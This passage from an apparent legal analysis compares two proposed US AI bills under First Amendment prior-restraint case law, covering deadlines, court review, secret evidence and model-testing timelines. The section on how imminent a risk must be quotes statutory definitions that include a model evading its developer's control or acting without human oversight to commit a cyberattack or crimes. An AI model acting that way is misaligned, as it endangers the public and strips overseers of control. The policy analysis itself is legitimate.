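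| Who starts the court case | The government, at least when it judges content | Not stated | The developer, after a final order |
| Burden of proof | On the government, in court | Not stated | On the Secretary at the agency's hearing; in practice on the developer in court |
| Speed of decision | A prompt ruling by a judge | No deadline | Agency decides within 30 days of a hearing request; court sets a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for ruling |
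| What happens if the agency is silent | The restraint ends unless officials go to court | Unclear; an unfinished test might block release | Developers can release; a provisional or final order expires |

The last row shows the biggest practical difference between the bills. Under section 8, a model reaches the public unless the Secretary acts, and a provisional order expires if the Secretary takes no further action. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

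### The longest wait for a judge

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary must decide by day 40 and can issue a final order as late as day 45, just before the provisional order expires. If the developer sues that day, the court must set a schedule by day 55. The final order runs until day 135.

The FRONTIER Act does not require the court to have ruled by then. With three renewals, the restraint would last until day 405, and the Secretary could renew it again. Neither bill therefore limits how long a restraint can last before a court must rule, although the FRONTIER Act does require the Secretary to justify each renewal in writing. A developer can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing sooner. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order expires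 a week later unless a final order replaces it.

The 45 days before an ordinary lawsuit are slightly fewer than the 50 to 57 for which the Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film ordinance, and about three times the 14 it allowed customs officials. The lack of a deadline for the court may not invalidate the bill. In *Littleton*, the justices trusted ordinary judges to act quickly when delay threatened speech, and here Congress would be telling them to do so. But section 8 bars any court from reviewing or suspending a provisional order until a final one exists, so judges could not act quickly during the first 45 days, a restriction that the bookstore in *Littleton* did not face.

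The 45-day bar on court challenges has an exception for claims that "this section" violates the Constitution, so a developer could argue on day 1 that section 8 lacks *Freedman*'s safeguards. The exception less clearly covers a developer who accepts section 8 but says the Secretary used it to punish a chatbot's politics, because that is a complaint about one order. The developer would call this a claim that the section is unconstitutional as applied, and a judge might agree in order to avoid deciding whether Congress can keep such a claim out of court for 45 days. Congress could settle the matter by mentioning orders in the exception.

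The exception may also affect where developers can sue. The FRONTIER Act sends ordinary challenges to Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's narrow reading of the nexus test in *Green* would apply. But the exception refers to "a court of the United States", so a California developer could argue that it can bring a *Lakewood* challenge in California, under the Ninth Circuit's broader reading.

Another provision would make it harder for a developer to test the law by breaking it, as Ronald Freedman did. A developer that ignored a final order could not contest the order's validity in the enforcement case, though the exception might still let it challenge section 8 itself. The developer would also risk penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison.

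A court might find it easier to uphold S. 2938 than the FRONTIER Act, even though S. 2938 is vaguer. S. 2938 leaves out deadlines and court review, and the Supreme Court has read deadlines into a customs law that lacked them. The FRONTIER Act expressly forbids early review of provisional orders, so a court could not add it without contradicting Congress. In this respect the Act is closer to the postal law that the Court refused to rewrite in *Blount v. Rizzi*, although its exception for constitutional claims gives a court more textual basis for allowing review.

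Section 8 also covers models that nobody has examined. Unless the order says otherwise, it applies to any later model that someone bound by the order trains "in substantial part" on the stopped model's outputs or weights. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a company from copying a dangerous model under a new name. But the later model might not share the danger, or might not exist when the Secretary signs the order. If models are speech, this looks like the Minnesota order in *Near*, which stopped future issues of a newspaper because of past ones. Congress could keep the rule for modified copies and require a new finding for any other model.

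### How imminent is "imminent"?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

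The case for this standard is good. It names particular dangers and attaches numbers to them, so a judge would know what evidence to ask for, unlike with "unsafe" or Birmingham's "public welfare". None of the dangers concerns a model's opinions. The bill also excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the Secretary could not block a model for repeating a textbook. Courts have accepted looser language. Chicago's park officials could refuse a permit for an "unreasonable danger" to health or safety, and the Third Circuit found "may be used to program" clear enough for a law that carries prison time.

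The case against the bill starts with its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition requires the risk to be imminent but doesn't specify when the harm would occur. If a model released today could help someone build a weapon in five years, the risk is arguably present now. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, because any model that poses a catastrophic risk poses it now.

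The bill also does not specify how likely the harm has to be. A risk is "material" if it matters, and when thousands of lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance may matter to a cautious official. A judge who can overturn only arbitrary or unlawful orders would usually defer to that estimate. The Secretary "may" stop a model but does not have to, and so could act against one company and ignore another whose model is just as dangerous. *Thomas* tolerated some flexibility of this kind, but in that case Chicago was waiving minor defects in park applications, while here the Secretary would be choosing which company's product to take away from the public.

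The list of dangers is probably definite enough to survive a facial challenge under *Lakewood*. The definition of "imminent" is the part most likely to be a problem, but Congress could easily fix it. An official is allowed to act before a judge does because there may be no time for a judge to rule, so Congress could define an imminent risk as one likely to cause the harm before a court could rule. The Secretary would then need ordinary court proceedings to stop a model whose danger was serious but slower.

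S. 2938 has much looser definitions. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when a user asks for three. The adverse incidents that the department would study include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. These definitions do little constitutional harm as long as the department uses them only to collect data. They would be very hard to defend if Congress later made them grounds for refusing a license.

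### Repairing the bills

Vagle wants First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights. Conner, in the article for the Center for American Progress, accepts that the executive branch may need a power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants it to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. Conner calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act "early attempts" at some of this. Published criteria, release by default at a deadline, and court review that can handle secret evidence would improve both federal bills.

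**Published criteria.** Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that power over AI companies without clear rules puts protected expression at risk. This is a broader version of Conner's complaint about the unpublished federal framework. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions.

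But the bill gives the department a reason not to publish its methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if "the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", so the department can avoid the assessment by never publishing any. Congress could reverse this incentive by allowing a final order only under methods the department has already published. Methods published in advance will miss some dangers, so the Secretary could still use a provisional order against a new danger and publish the method before making the order final.

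The FRONTIER Act already does most of what release by default requires. S. 2938 would need a fixed access period, say 30 days, after which a developer counts as having participated. If Congress wanted officials to be able to stop the model, it would also have to let them do so by going to court.

Release by default is riskier for open weights, because nobody can recall them if a test that finishes on day 31 turns out badly. Vagle notes that open-weight models are "surging in popularity", so the case is not rare. Section 8 suggests a compromise, since it lets the Secretary restrict a model only "through particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could let a developer host a model while the government asks a judge to keep the weights private for longer. A large company would lose fairly little, but a university group that can't afford to host its model publicly would lose everything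 it had planned to release. The government should therefore still have to justify the longer hold quickly.

**Sealed court review.** The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the hearing, with no exception for secrets. If the best evidence against a model came from a spy in a foreign laboratory, the Secretary would have to show it to the developer or leave it out of the case. The bill provides a classified annex for Congress but no similar procedure for the developer or the judge.

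A judge could read such evidence in private and let lawyers with security clearances argue about it for the developer. The judge should publish as much of the ruling as possible. If the whole case stayed secret, other developers would learn nothing about what the standard means, and the public could not tell whether the government had blocked a model because of alarming biology test results or for political reasons.

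An override by Congress is a weaker protection. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress generally has to pass a law to cancel an executive decision, and the President can veto that law. A developer that officials dislike may also have little support in Congress. Telling Congress about each order within three days, as the FRONTIER Act requires, could still expose abuse early.

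Conner also wants these limits to apply whatever legal authority the government uses, which may be the most valuable proposal in the Center for American Progress article. The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this. It would bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would let a developer sue an official who tried. The rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might reach a private request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But an official could avoid the rule by giving a different reason. The June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite it too.

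### Can anyone test a model that quickly?

The strongest practical objection to all these deadlines is that a careful test of a new model may take longer than a court would allow. If the earlier virus test with 40 untrained people took three weeks for recruitment, eight for laboratory work and one for analysis, the office would need 84 days. The Supreme Court gave customs officials and the trial court a combined 74 days. A judge would then have to learn enough biology to decide whether the test was sound.

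An office that has to decide by day 30 may miss a real danger, or it may order a stop because it has not had time to rule one out. Nobody knows yet whether there will be enough qualified testers. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow for a shortage, since its outside assessments do not become mandatory until a year after the department licenses an auditor who can take on a client, and the Act calls for annual reports on whether auditors can meet demand.

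Starting tests earlier would help, because *Freedman* limits how long officials can hold up a release, and tests run during development don't delay it. S. 2938 already covers a developer from the time it takes steps to begin a training run, and the FRONTIER Act's auditors would monitor the largest developers continuously. The slow laboratory study could use an early version of the model, leaving only quick checks for the finished one. This works less well if late training changes what the model can do, as it sometimes would, and it requires a developer to let officials into its laboratory months before the model is ready to sell.

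A judge could also extend the deadline. If the quick checks look alarming but the laboratory study needs six more weeks, the government could show a court the early results and ask for that time. The judge would decide only whether the evidence justifies waiting, not yet whether the model is dangerous. Most models would be released on schedule, and only the few with worrying early results would face the longer wait.

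The Supreme Court has allowed for different time limits in different settings, so a court might accept more than 74 days for a model whose weights cannot be recalled once released. The same wait would be hard to defend for a hosted chatbot that the company can switch off in an hour.

None of this justifies leaving out a deadline, as S. 2938 does. If the department had 30 days and could ask a judge for more, it would have to explain why a particular test was taking so long. Under the bill as written, a developer could wait just as long whether the test was difficult, the office was short of staff, or an official had given the file low priority.
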